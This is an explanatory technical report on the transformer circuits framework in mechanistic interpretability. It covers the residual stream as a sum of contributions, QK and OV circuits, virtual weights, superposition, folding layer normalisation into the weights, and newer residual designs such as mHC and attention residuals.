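# The mathematical framework for transformer circuits: how attention heads and MLP layers pass information through the residual stream

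## What a transformer computes and what the framework adds

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The mathematical framework for transformer circuits is a way to write this computation as a sum of many small contributions, so that researchers can study where each one comes from and what it does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, sets out the framework. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out from a network's weights and activations how the network produces its behaviour. A circuit is a group of parts of the network, with the connections between them, that together carry out some piece of that behaviour.

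The rewriting leaves the model's output as it was. Only the description changes, so the ordinary description has to come first.

### One sentence through the model

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Most language models since then have kept only the decoder, and the framework deals with these decoder-only models.

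The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of continuing the words "The keys to the cabinet". The verb has to agree with "keys", four words back, and not with "cabinet", the singular noun just before it. So "are" is a good continuation and "is" a bad one, and a model that looked only at "cabinet" would probably get it wrong.

First, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. Suppose it produces five tokens here, one per word. The embedding matrix W_E has one column for each vocabulary entry, and the model looks up the five columns it needs. Each column is a vector of d_model numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, d_model is 768, and the sizes below are also for that model. A token's embedding is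 the same wherever the token appears, so the model needs another source of information about position. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sine and cosine values to each embedding. Many recent models instead rotate some of the vectors inside the attention heads by an angle that depends on position.

The five vectors then pass through 12 layers. Each layer consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, each of which adds its result to the vector already at that position. This running sum is the residual stream. Before an attention or MLP layer reads a vector, layer normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale, which keeps training stable.

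Attention is the only step in which information passes from one token position to another. An attention layer has 12 heads working in parallel, and each head has its own matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. With $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$, a head computes

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

These are the query, the key and the value, each with d_head = 64 numbers. The query represents the current token when the head compares it with the others. The key represents the token on the other side of that comparison, and the value is the material the head will carry over from that token. The head scores each pair of positions by a dot product and turns the scores into weights with a softmax, a function that makes all numbers positive and scales them to sum to one:

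$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The sum runs only over positions up to $i$. This is the causal mask: in practice the code sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that its weight comes out as zero. The weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. The head mixes the values in those proportions and maps the mixture back to 768 dimensions with an output matrix W_O:

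$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i.$$

Suppose that at "cabinet" one head gives the five tokens scores of 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.04, 0.78, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.11. If the value vectors are of similar size, most of what the head adds at "cabinet" comes from "keys", which could include the information that "keys" is plural.

Dividing the scores by the square root of d_head helps training. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head. Without the division, typical scores with 64 dimensions would be around 8 in size, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token and leave very small gradients. Vaswani and colleagues chose a dot product over a small network for comparing queries and keys because computers multiply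 matrices very fast.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to expand it from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each of these numbers (the neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to 768.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at "cabinet" into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits $\ell_t$, and another softmax makes them into probabilities:

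$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln p_{\text{correct}}.$$

If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.4 and the next token in the training text is "are", the loss is about 0.92. Assigning equal probability to 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. Training adjusts all the matrices to lower the average loss. The model makes a prediction at every position, so the vector at "The" is used to predict "keys", and the vector at "keys" is used to predict "to". The causal mask prevents each position from reading later tokens, including the one being predicted.

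| Matrix | Rows × columns | Job |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | 768 × 50,000 | token to vector |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V (per head) | 64 × 768 each | vector to query, key, value |
| W_O (per head) | 768 × 64 | mixed values back to the residual stream |
| MLP input | 3,072 × 768 | vector to neurons |
| MLP output | 768 × 3,072 | neurons back to the residual stream |
| W_U | 50,000 × 768 | final vector to logits |

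With these shapes, one attention layer has about 2.4 million weights and one MLP layer about 4.7 million. Larger models have more of the same parts. Jurafsky and Martin give a range of 12 to 96 or more layers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several changes in newer transformer designs, including grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, and mixture-of-experts layers, which replace the single MLP with many and use only a few for each token. An analyst has to adapt the framework's calculations to these designs, but the layers still add their results to a running sum.

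### What the usual formulas leave out of sight

The standard formula packs all positions together. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, Vaswani and colleagues write attention as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is their name for d_head. They then join the results of all the heads end to end and multiply by one large output matrix. That suits a graphics processor very well. It also means that the layer's output appears as a single vector, and nobody can point to the part of it that came from, say, head 7. Elhage and colleagues observe that cutting the large matrix into one block per head gives the same output as a plain sum, with one term for each head.

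Elhage and colleagues expect that the form of a computation that is easiest to understand will often differ from the one that runs fastest. For example, the framework replaces W_Q and W_K with a single product, $W_Q^T W_K$, which has 768 × 768 entries, six times as many as the two smaller matrices together. They call running a model this way "horribly inefficient". An analyst studies the product but leaves the model running on the original code.

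Attention patterns are easy to plot, and Vaswani and colleagues remarked from such plots that many heads seemed to track sentence structure. The plotted weights give only the proportions in which a head mixes the value vectors. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the weights don't reflect how large those vectors are. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on "The", where the value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on "keys", where it has length 5. Then "keys" contributes 0.5 to the mixture and "The" only 0.09, although "The" has nine times the weight. Elhage and colleagues found that heads with nothing to match often put most of their weight on a default token, such as the first one, whose value vector is small.

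Size doesn't show what the head moved either. To find that out, one has to follow the value through W_O and see which later parts respond to it. After the first layer, the vector at "keys" describes more than that word, because earlier heads have added information from other positions. From 2019 onward, researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's output at all. Elhage and colleagues give a partial answer for attention-only models: an attention pattern is a fair guide when a head acts alone, but it can mislead when one head's output feeds another.

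### What the 2021 paper set out to do

Elhage and colleagues compare their aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The Distill Circuits thread had earlier tried to do the same for InceptionV1, an image classifier, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no comparable project for language models. They wanted one for safety reasons, because developers keep discovering unexpected behaviour in models long after training, and understanding the mechanism might explain or even predict this behaviour.

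"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies models with zero, one and two layers, while GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had 96. The zero-layer model only embeds a token and unembeds it, so it can at most learn which token tends to follow which. The one-layer and two-layer models add attention, typically with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, but have no MLP layers. In the one-layer model, each head can link one earlier token to the current prediction. In the two-layer model, second-layer heads can use the output of first-layer heads, and some become induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

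"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" leaves out the MLP layers, which it calls "a very dramatic simplification". It also leaves biases and layer normalisation out of its equations, but describes this as much less serious because most of both can be folded into the neighbouring matrices.

Most of the mathematics was not new, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. The residual stream goes back to the highway networks and LSTMs of Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, and to the residual networks that later became standard for images. The closest forerunner is *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), which writes the output of a stack of attention layers as a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either goes through one head or skips the layer. With 12 layers of 12 heads, there are 13 choices at each layer and about 23 trillion paths, of which 144 go through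 exactly one head and 9,504 through exactly two. Dong and colleagues used the sum to prove that attention without skips or MLP layers rapidly makes all token positions alike as layers are added. Elhage and colleagues arrived at the same structure and used it to interpret trained weights, and they describe that use as their contribution.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* reports "much less success" with MLP layers, which hold two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer's layers. Attention-only methods can explain less than the remaining third, because many heads work together with MLP layers. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii note in *Formulation* (2024), a set of course notes, that the paper deals almost entirely with attention. The paper claims to understand even the one-layer model only as one might understand a giant linear regression, in which every number has a meaning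 but there are too many to keep in mind. A later correction fixed a software bug that had affected one diagram of the two-layer model. The corrected diagram shows more interaction between heads than the original, although the main connection stands.

The framework's vocabulary has spread. Jurafsky and Martin now teach the transformer block as a residual stream, and Barez et al. begin their account of transformer computation from the same sum. Notation differs between these works. Elhage et al. and Barez et al. use column vectors and multiply by matrices on the left, as this report does. Jurafsky and Martin and Ferrando et al. use row vectors and multiply by matrices on the right, so a product such as $W_O W_V$ appears in Ferrando et al.'s primer as $W_V W_O$. Heads are labeled by layer and number, so L4H11 is head 11 of layer 4, with both counts starting from 0.

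### The order of work

An analysis in this style usually goes through six steps.

1. Prepare the weights. The analyst folds the fixed parts of layer normalisation, and the biases where possible, into the matrices next to them. A rescaling that depends on the input remains.
2. Split each head into the part that sets where it attends (the QK circuit) and the part that sets what it moves (the OV circuit).
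3. Expand the paths, by multiplying out the layers into a sum with one term for each route from input to output.
4. Find which parts are connected. There are far too many paths to read one by one, so the analyst multiplies the output matrix of one part by the input matrix of a later one and looks for unusually strong links.
5. Test by intervention. Strong weights show that a connection could matter. To learn whether it does, the analyst removes a part's output during a run, or swaps in the output from another text, and measures what changes.
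6. Read the output, by splitting the logit of a token into the amounts that the different parts contributed.

Reading a head's output and intervening on it can be done in either order. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), which studies a model that places digits in a Sudoku grid, reads the output first. An attention map showed that a head took information mainly from digits already placed in the middle columns. Multiplying that head's output by the unembedding matrix then showed that the head used this information to lower the logits of digits already present in a column and raise those of digits still missing. The last check was ablation, which replaced a head's output with its average. Ablating L4H6, which covers columns 4 to 6, changed the logits by 1.43 on the target and −0.17 on the control. For L5H8, which covers rows 7 to 9, the changes were 1.69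 and −0.22.

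## Writing the residual stream as a sum of what each part adds

Because attention and MLP layers only ever add to the residual stream, the vector at position $i$ on entry to some layer is

$$x_i = W_E t_i + p_i + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $t_i$ picks out the token's column of W_E, $p_i$ is the position vector, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the vector that part $c$ added at position $i$. The sum runs over all the heads and MLP layers that come earlier. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, starts from this equation. Models that rotate queries and keys instead of adding position vectors have no $p_i$ term.

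GPT-2 small has 12 heads and one MLP per layer, so, ignoring biases, the vector entering layer 5 is a sum of 2 + 5 × 13 = 67 vectors, and the final vector is a sum of 158. Newer models have longer sums. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count 234 heads and MLP layers in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B.

Whatever a layer reads splits in the same way, because a layer reads by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and multiplication distributes over a sum. For a query,

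$$W_Q x_i = W_Q W_E t_i + W_Q p_i + \sum_c W_Q \Delta_c(i).$$

Suppose that in "The keys to the cabinet", L2H7 has copied the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet". When a head in layer 5 computes its query at that position, one of the 67 terms comes from L2H7, and an analyst can compute that term separately and compare it with the other 66.

The split is exact, but it goes back only one step. It gives L2H7's contribution to the query but doesn't explain why L2H7 wrote what it did. That depends on what L2H7 read, and the softmax makes this dependence nonlinear. An MLP layer's output also depends nonlinearly on its input.

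### Virtual weights and subspaces

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Suppose the MLP layer in layer 2 has neuron activations $m$. It writes $W_{out} m$, and the MLP layer in layer 9 reads the stream with its own input matrix $W_{in}$. The contribution of layer 2 to the inputs of layer 9's neurons is then

$$W_{in} (W_{out}\, m) = (W_{in} W_{out})\, m.$$

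The product $W_{in} W_{out}$ holds the virtual weights between the two layers. It has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, one for each pair of neurons, and the model's code never computes it. The six layers in between don't change it, because they only add terms to the stream. This is why Li and Subramani, like most people who search for circuits, allow connections between distant layers. An attention head has three matrices that read from the stream, so an earlier part has separate virtual weights to the head's queries, keys and values.

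In a residual stream with four dimensions, one part might write a = (2, 0, 0, −2) and another might write b = (1, 1, −1, −1). A later part that reads the stream by taking its dot product with r = (0, 1, −1, 0) gets 2 from b and 0 from a. The later part has no connection to the part that wrote a, because r and a are at right angles.

Parts of a real model can write to separate subspaces in the same way. A head in GPT-2 small has 64-dimensional values, so it writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream, which has room for twelve such subspaces without overlap. A vector that layer 1 writes into one of them stays there until another part removes it, so layer 9 can read it even if layers 2 to 8 don't use it. This seems to matter in trained models, where Wang found that 70–89% of head pairs were aligned far more or far less closely than chance would give.

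### Do single coordinates mean anything?

It is tempting to look at, say, the 138th number in the stream and ask what it stands for. Nothing in the sum gives that number a meaning. Let $Q$ be any rotation of the 768-dimensional space. Replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream by $QW$, and every matrix $R$ that reads from it by $RQ^T$. Each connection then becomes

$$(RQ^T)(QW) = RW,$$

because $Q^TQ$ is the identity. All the virtual weights stay as they were and so does the model's output, although every number in the stream has changed. Elhage and colleagues express this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis. MLP neurons are different. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neuron activations would change the result.

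In a trained model, a few of the 768 coordinates, known as outlier dimensions, take far larger values than the rest. If training also did not depend on the choice of axes, we would expect all the coordinates to look much alike. Wang cites 2021 work by Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that in models such as GPT-2 and BERT, one to three coordinates often dominated the similarity between two vectors. As a rough example, if two vectors both have 50 in one coordinate and unrelated values of around 1 in the other 767, their cosine similarity is 2,500 / 3,267, or about 0.77, all because of the one outlier they share.

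The architecture permits any rotation of the residual stream, but training favours particular axes in at least two ways. The Adam optimiser, which most developers use, scales each weight's update separately, so training in rotated coordinates would lead to a different model. Layer normalisation also has learned weights that act on one coordinate at a time.

Similarity scores can mislead an analyst. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the large coordinates dominating these scores were often not the ones that mattered to the model's behaviour. Wang identified a two-dimensional subspace, distinct from the outlier dimensions, and found that deleting it removed 82–96% of six models' ability to copy from earlier text.

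### More writers than room

The stream has far fewer dimensions than the parts that use it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In Elhage and colleagues' example, layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the 25 earlier layers have 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the stream has to carry their outputs to about as many neurons in later layers. Halfway through GPT-2 small, the earlier layers have 24 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Token embeddings and unembeddings also use some of the dimensions, although Elhage and colleagues found that they mostly use a fairly small fraction in models with a wide stream.

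This figure counts neurons rather than measuring how much information passes through the residual stream. Many neurons are inactive on any given token, and others carry overlapping information, so the real demand for dimensions is probably well below a hundredfold. It would have to be very far below that for every neuron to get its own dimension.

A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but a model can store more features than that through superposition, which uses directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in magnitude. If a later part of the model reads along one feature's direction while ten other features of strength 1 are active, their overlaps add up to an error of roughly 0.11, which is tolerable.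 With 500 other features active, the error would be around 0.8, nearly as large as the signal, so superposition works only when few features are active at once.

Even with superposition, the residual stream is exactly the sum of what each part adds, but a single direction in it may carry information about many unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect the stream to be unusually hard to interpret, and prefer to study the virtual weights between pairs of parts.

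Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads free up room in the residual stream by erasing what other parts wrote. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights. If such a neuron reads 3 along some direction $u$, it can write −3 along $u$, leaving nothing there for later layers to read. Some heads mostly attend to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$, which would have a similar effect. This evidence comes from the weights, and the researchers note that such parts might delete information only under certain conditions.

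Erasure can mislead an analyst who reads the sum one term at a time. The sum contains both the original 3u and the later −3u, so ranking parts by the size of their contributions could put both near the top, even though the two terms cancel.

### Preparing the weights

So far the layers have read the stream directly. In a real model, each layer first applies layer normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the usual formula, here without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

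$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ contain a learned weight and bias for each coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Everything except the division by $\sigma$ is linear or constant, so the analyst can move it into neighbouring matrices.

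1. Collect the biases. The output biases of attention and MLP layers are the same for every input and form a constant term in the sum. A head's value bias $b_V$ can join them: attention weights sum to one, so the head always adds $W_O b_V$ wherever it attends. Query and key biases stay in the attention scores.
2. Fold in the learned weights. Replace each reading matrix $R$ by $R' = R\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$, and add $R\beta$ to that layer's input bias.
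3. Fold in the centring. Subtract from each column of every writing matrix the mean of that column, and do the same with the embeddings, the position vectors and the constant biases. Every write then has mean zero, and so does the stream. Nothing that a layer reads has changed, because the normalisation would have removed the mean anyway.
4. Run the model on the text of interest, record $\sigma$ at every position and every normalisation, and treat these values as constants.

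After the first three steps, the model should give the same logits as before, up to rounding. If the logits differ by more than that, a matrix was missed or folded twice. The rotation argument now holds with normalisation included, because the standard deviation of a vector with mean zero depends only on its length, and a rotation preserves length.

The input to any reading matrix now splits into

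$$R\,\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_c R' \Delta_c + \text{constant},$$

where the sum includes the embedding and position terms. For the recorded text this is still exact. The trouble starts when the analyst asks what would have happened if some part had written something else, because $\sigma$ depends on all the writes together.

In the four-dimensional example, the writes a = (2, 0, 0, −2) and b = (1, 1, −1, −1) sum to (3, 1, −1, −3), which has mean 0 and standard deviation √5, or 2.24. After normalisation, b contributes (0.45, 0.45, −0.45, −0.45). If another part writes a second copy of a, the sum becomes (5, 1, −1, −5) and the standard deviation rises to √13, or 3.61. The contribution of b falls to (0.28, 0.28, −0.28, −0.28), which is 0.62 of what it was, although b did not change. The total contribution of a grows by only about 24%, even though a is now written twice.

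The part that reads with r = (0, 1, −1, 0) gets nothing directly from a, but its input still drops from 0.89 to 0.55 when the second copy of a is added. One part can therefore affect another through the scale even with no virtual weights between them. Baroni and colleagues note that layer normalisation connects each part to almost every later one in this way.

Removing a part causes the opposite error. Without a, the standard deviation of b alone is 1, and the reader would get 2. An analyst who keeps $\sigma$ frozen at 2.24 would predict 0.89, less than half the true figure. It is safer to compute the effect both with the scale frozen and with it recalculated, and to be suspicious of any conclusion that appears in only one. In the GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues studied, the first token's vector was often close to ten times as long as the others, so a $\sigma$ averaged over positions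 describes it badly.

Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without first subtracting the mean. There is no centring to fold in, so step 3 is unnecessary. Adding the same amount to every coordinate can change RMSNorm's output but not LayerNorm's. For example, LayerNorm gives the same output for (4, 2, 0, −2) as for (3, 1, −1, −3), while RMSNorm divides the first by 2.45 and the second by 2.24 and doesn't remove the shift. The division still depends on the input, and the a-and-b example gives the same result.

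### Removing the division altogether

Freezing the scale when analysing a model is an approximation. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made it exact by changing the model itself, and Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average value and trained the model further to adapt. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model, so they removed the normalisations one at a time, starting with those before the MLP layers, then those feeding queries and keys, then those feeding values, and finally the one before the unembedding. An additional loss term kept the scale similar across positions. The procedure took between 300 and 800 training steps.

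On text filtered to exclude tokens missing from the fine-tuning data, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than in the best comparison model. Baroni and colleagues also compared frozen-scale estimates of each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the actual effect in GPT-2 small. The estimates were off by 49% of the average effect in the original model and 0% in the modified one.

Baroni and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation can't play a substantial role in language modelling. That seems a little strong, because removing its division step evidently had some effect. Further fine-tuning didn't close the gap in loss. The modified models were overconfident, and certain neurons in the last MLP layer that normally regulate confidence stopped having any effect. On unfiltered text, a very small number of sequences pushed the largest model's average loss to 130, although its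 median loss was close to normal.

The modified models are still useful for checking whether a result depends on the frozen scale. But attribution patching, a fast, gradient-based approximation to patching, was no more accurate on the modified GPT-2 small than on the comparison model with layer normalisation. Other nonlinear steps must therefore account for most of its error.

### Designs that change the sum itself

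In all the models described so far, a write reaches every later layer at full strength, apart from the division by $\sigma$. As more layers write to the stream, $\sigma$ tends to grow and each early write shrinks in proportion. The Kimi Team argue in *Attention Residuals* (2026) that this dilution obscures early information and forces later layers to write ever larger vectors to have any influence. Several developers have begun to replace the plain sum.

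Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, write the update as

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $X_l$ has one row for each stream, and attention and MLP layers count separately. $A_l$ mixes the streams into one ordinary vector for the layer to read, $F_l$ is the layer itself, $C_l$ distributes its output over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. The model computes all three sets of mixing weights partly from the current input.

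Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, multiply this out over many layers. The result is still a sum with one term per layer, but every later $B$ has acted on each term. Following a write from layer $l$ to the input of layer $m$ gives the write multiplied by

$$g = A_m B_{m-1} \cdots B_{l+1} C_l.$$

The shapes of these matrices make $g$ a single number. The virtual weight matrix in this design is therefore $g\,RW$, and its strength varies from token to token. In an ordinary transformer, $g$ is always 1. Suppose a layer writes only to the first of two streams and a later layer reads only the second. If each $B$ in between moves 10% of each stream into the other, $g$ is 0.1 with one mixing step and 0.18 with two.

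If the mixing matrices are unrestricted, these factors can become very large. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues measured amplification by a factor of up to about 3,000 from the repeated mixing. Their manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) require every $B$ to have non-negative entries, with each row and each column summing to one. A product of such matrices has the same property. This reduced the maximum to about 1.6. The entries of $A$ and $C$ can't be negative either, so in mHC $g$ can weaken or strengthen a write but never reverse it. The model's final training loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections. In an earlier comparison with unrestricted matrices, mixing by $B$ alone had brought most of the gain, so developers have a reason to keep this mixing even though it complicates the sum.

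DeepSeek-AI used mHC in two released models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model with four streams, whose output scale was changed to stop repeated amplification from producing extreme activations in deep layers.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters, removed two streams at a time and then restored one. They kept the mixing matrices frozen at their normal values during these tests, much as analysts freeze $\sigma$. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 undid only 67%, although the two held fairly similar representations. They tested only one small model, which seldom ranked the right answer highly on factual prompts, so the roles of its streams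 may not carry over to larger models.

The Kimi Team's attention residuals go further and give up the running sum. Each layer takes its own weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs:

$$h_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{i\to l}\, v_i.$$

The weights $\alpha$ come from a softmax over depth. Each layer has a learned vector that the model compares with the normalised earlier outputs, so the weights differ between tokens. To save memory, a block version divides the layers into about eight groups, adds up the outputs within each group as usual, and applies the softmax only between groups. The Kimi Team found that the block version matched the loss of a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. Kimi (2026) has since built the 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3 on attention residuals, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model from another developer that uses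 the block version.

| Design | Factor on an earlier write | Changes with the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 1 | no |
| Hyper-connections | $g$, any size or sign | yes |
| mHC | $g$, never negative | yes |
| Attention residuals | $\alpha$, between 0 and 1 | yes |

In each of these designs, an analyst can record the factors during a run and use them to split a layer's input exactly, before the usual division by $\sigma$. With attention residuals, the model computes the factors explicitly, so an analyst may be tempted to treat them as a direct measure of information flow.

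*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter model that had to look up values in a short list. In the inputs to MLP layers, the group of layers still being summed had an average weight of 0.60 and the embedding had 0.23, but cutting off the embedding lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.4, compared with 1.3 for the current group. Cutting off the most recently completed group, which had a weight of nearly 0.1, made no detectable difference. Like attention patterns, the weights don't reliably show how much each source affects the answer.

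## Splitting an attention head into where it looks and what it moves

An attention head sets how much to take from each position and transforms what it takes. The standard formulas spread these two jobs over four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices in pairs, which gives one matrix for each job.

### From four matrices to two

One large output matrix for a whole layer gives the same result as a separate matrix for each head. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads produces a mixture $r$ of 64 numbers, and cutting the 768 × 768 output matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns gives

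$$\left[W_O^{0},\, \dots,\, W_O^{11}\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{0}\\ \vdots \\ r^{11}\end{bmatrix} = W_O^{0}r^{0} + \dots + W_O^{11}r^{11}.$$

Each block multiplies only its own head's mixture, so an analyst can take the heads one at a time.

For a single head, substitute the formula for the values into the formula for the output:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j.$$

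The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is a single number, so it can move past the matrices. What remains is the product W_OV = W_O W_V, the head's OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues write the whole operation as

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\cdot x.$$

$x$ can be viewed as a table with one column per position and 768 rows. The tensor product, $\otimes$, combines two operations on this table. $A$ mixes the columns with each other, using the same weights for every row, and $W_{OV}$ applies the same transformation to each column. The operations can be applied in either order. In ordinary matrix notation, with $X$ for the table, the result is $W_{OV} X A^T$.

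The scores simplify in the same way:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} = \frac{x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\text{mask}\!\left(\frac{X^T W_{QK} X}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right)\right).$$

Here "mask" is the causal mask, and the softmax works along each row. Elhage and colleagues shorten the attention formula to $A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$, leaving out the scaling. The product W_QK = W_Q^T W_K is the QK circuit. It is generally not symmetric, so the score from "cabinet" to "keys" differs from what the score from "keys" to "cabinet" would be without the mask.

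Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax, so only the differences between scores for the same destination matter. A score of 5 at one destination may produce less attention than a score of 2 at another. A bias on the keys has no effect in this form of attention because it adds the same number to every score in the row. A bias on the queries does affect attention, because it adds $b_Q^T W_K x_j$, a preference for certain source vectors at every destination.

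Keys and queries affect the model only through W_QK, and values only through W_OV. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) points out that multiplying W_K by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$ and W_Q by the transpose of $M$'s inverse leaves W_QK unchanged. A similar change to W_V and W_O leaves W_OV unchanged. A single entry of a key or value therefore has no more meaning on its own than a single coordinate of the residual stream.

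The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) uses row-vector notation, in which the two products are $W_Q W_K^T$ and $W_V W_O$. The first is the same matrix as W_QK here, but the second is the transpose of W_OV, so its columns span the directions the head reads and its rows span the directions it writes, rather than the reverse.

### A head small enough to work by hand

Suppose the residual stream has four dimensions. The first is 1 for nouns, the second is 1 for the subject of the sentence, the third is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the fourth is empty. In "The keys to the cabinet", "keys" is (1, 1, 1, 0), "cabinet" is (1, 0, −1, 0), and the other three words are zero throughout. A head with d_head = 1 has

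$$W_Q = (3, 0, 0, 0), \quad W_K = (0, 1, 0, 0), \quad W_V = (0, 0, 1, 0), \quad W_O = (0, 0, 0, 2)^T.$$

W_QK has a single non-zero entry, a 3 in row 1 and column 2, so nouns attend to subjects. W_OV also has a single non-zero entry, a 2 in row 4 and column 3, which copies the source word's number, doubled, into the empty dimension.

At "cabinet", the score for "keys" is 3 and the other four scores are 0. The softmax gives "keys" a weight of 0.834 and the others 0.042 each. W_OV turns "keys" into (0, 0, 0, 2) and "cabinet" into (0, 0, 0, −2), so the head writes 0.834 × 2 − 0.042 × 2, or about 1.58, into the fourth dimension. A later layer could use that number to make "are" more likely than "is".

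If "keys" becomes "key", its third coordinate becomes −1 and the head writes −1.75, but the attention pattern doesn't change because W_K doesn't read that coordinate. If "keys" instead stays plural but loses its subject mark, W_OV still turns it into (0, 0, 0, 2). But all five scores become 0, so every word gets a weight of 0.2, the contributions from "keys" and "cabinet" cancel, and the head writes nothing.

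The LessWrong tutorial *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* separates where a head looks from what it moves in a trained model with one layer, one head and no MLP. The model learned to output the largest of up to six integers between 0 and 63. A plot of the QK scores for every pair of integers showed nothing interpretable until it included the position vectors. It then showed that larger integers always got higher scores. The head therefore attended most to the largest integer, and the OV circuit raised the logit of whichever integer the head attended to.

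### Low rank

In GPT-2 small, W_QK and W_OV each have 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but both have rank at most 64, because everything has to pass through a query, key or value of 64 numbers. W_OV is therefore a sum of at most 64 simple channels,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} c_k\; \text{out}_k\, \text{in}_k^T,$$

where each channel measures how far the source vector extends along one direction, multiplies the result by a strength $c_k$, and writes it along another direction. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix routine, finds these directions.

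The other 704 dimensions of a source vector have no effect on what the head moves. The head also reads its keys and queries from 64-dimensional subspaces, which may differ from the one it reads values from. In the toy head, all three are different. On average, a random vector has only a twelfth of its squared length in any one of them. Elhage and colleagues put typical ratios of d_head to d_model between about 1/10 and 1/100, so heads in large models often read an even smaller share.

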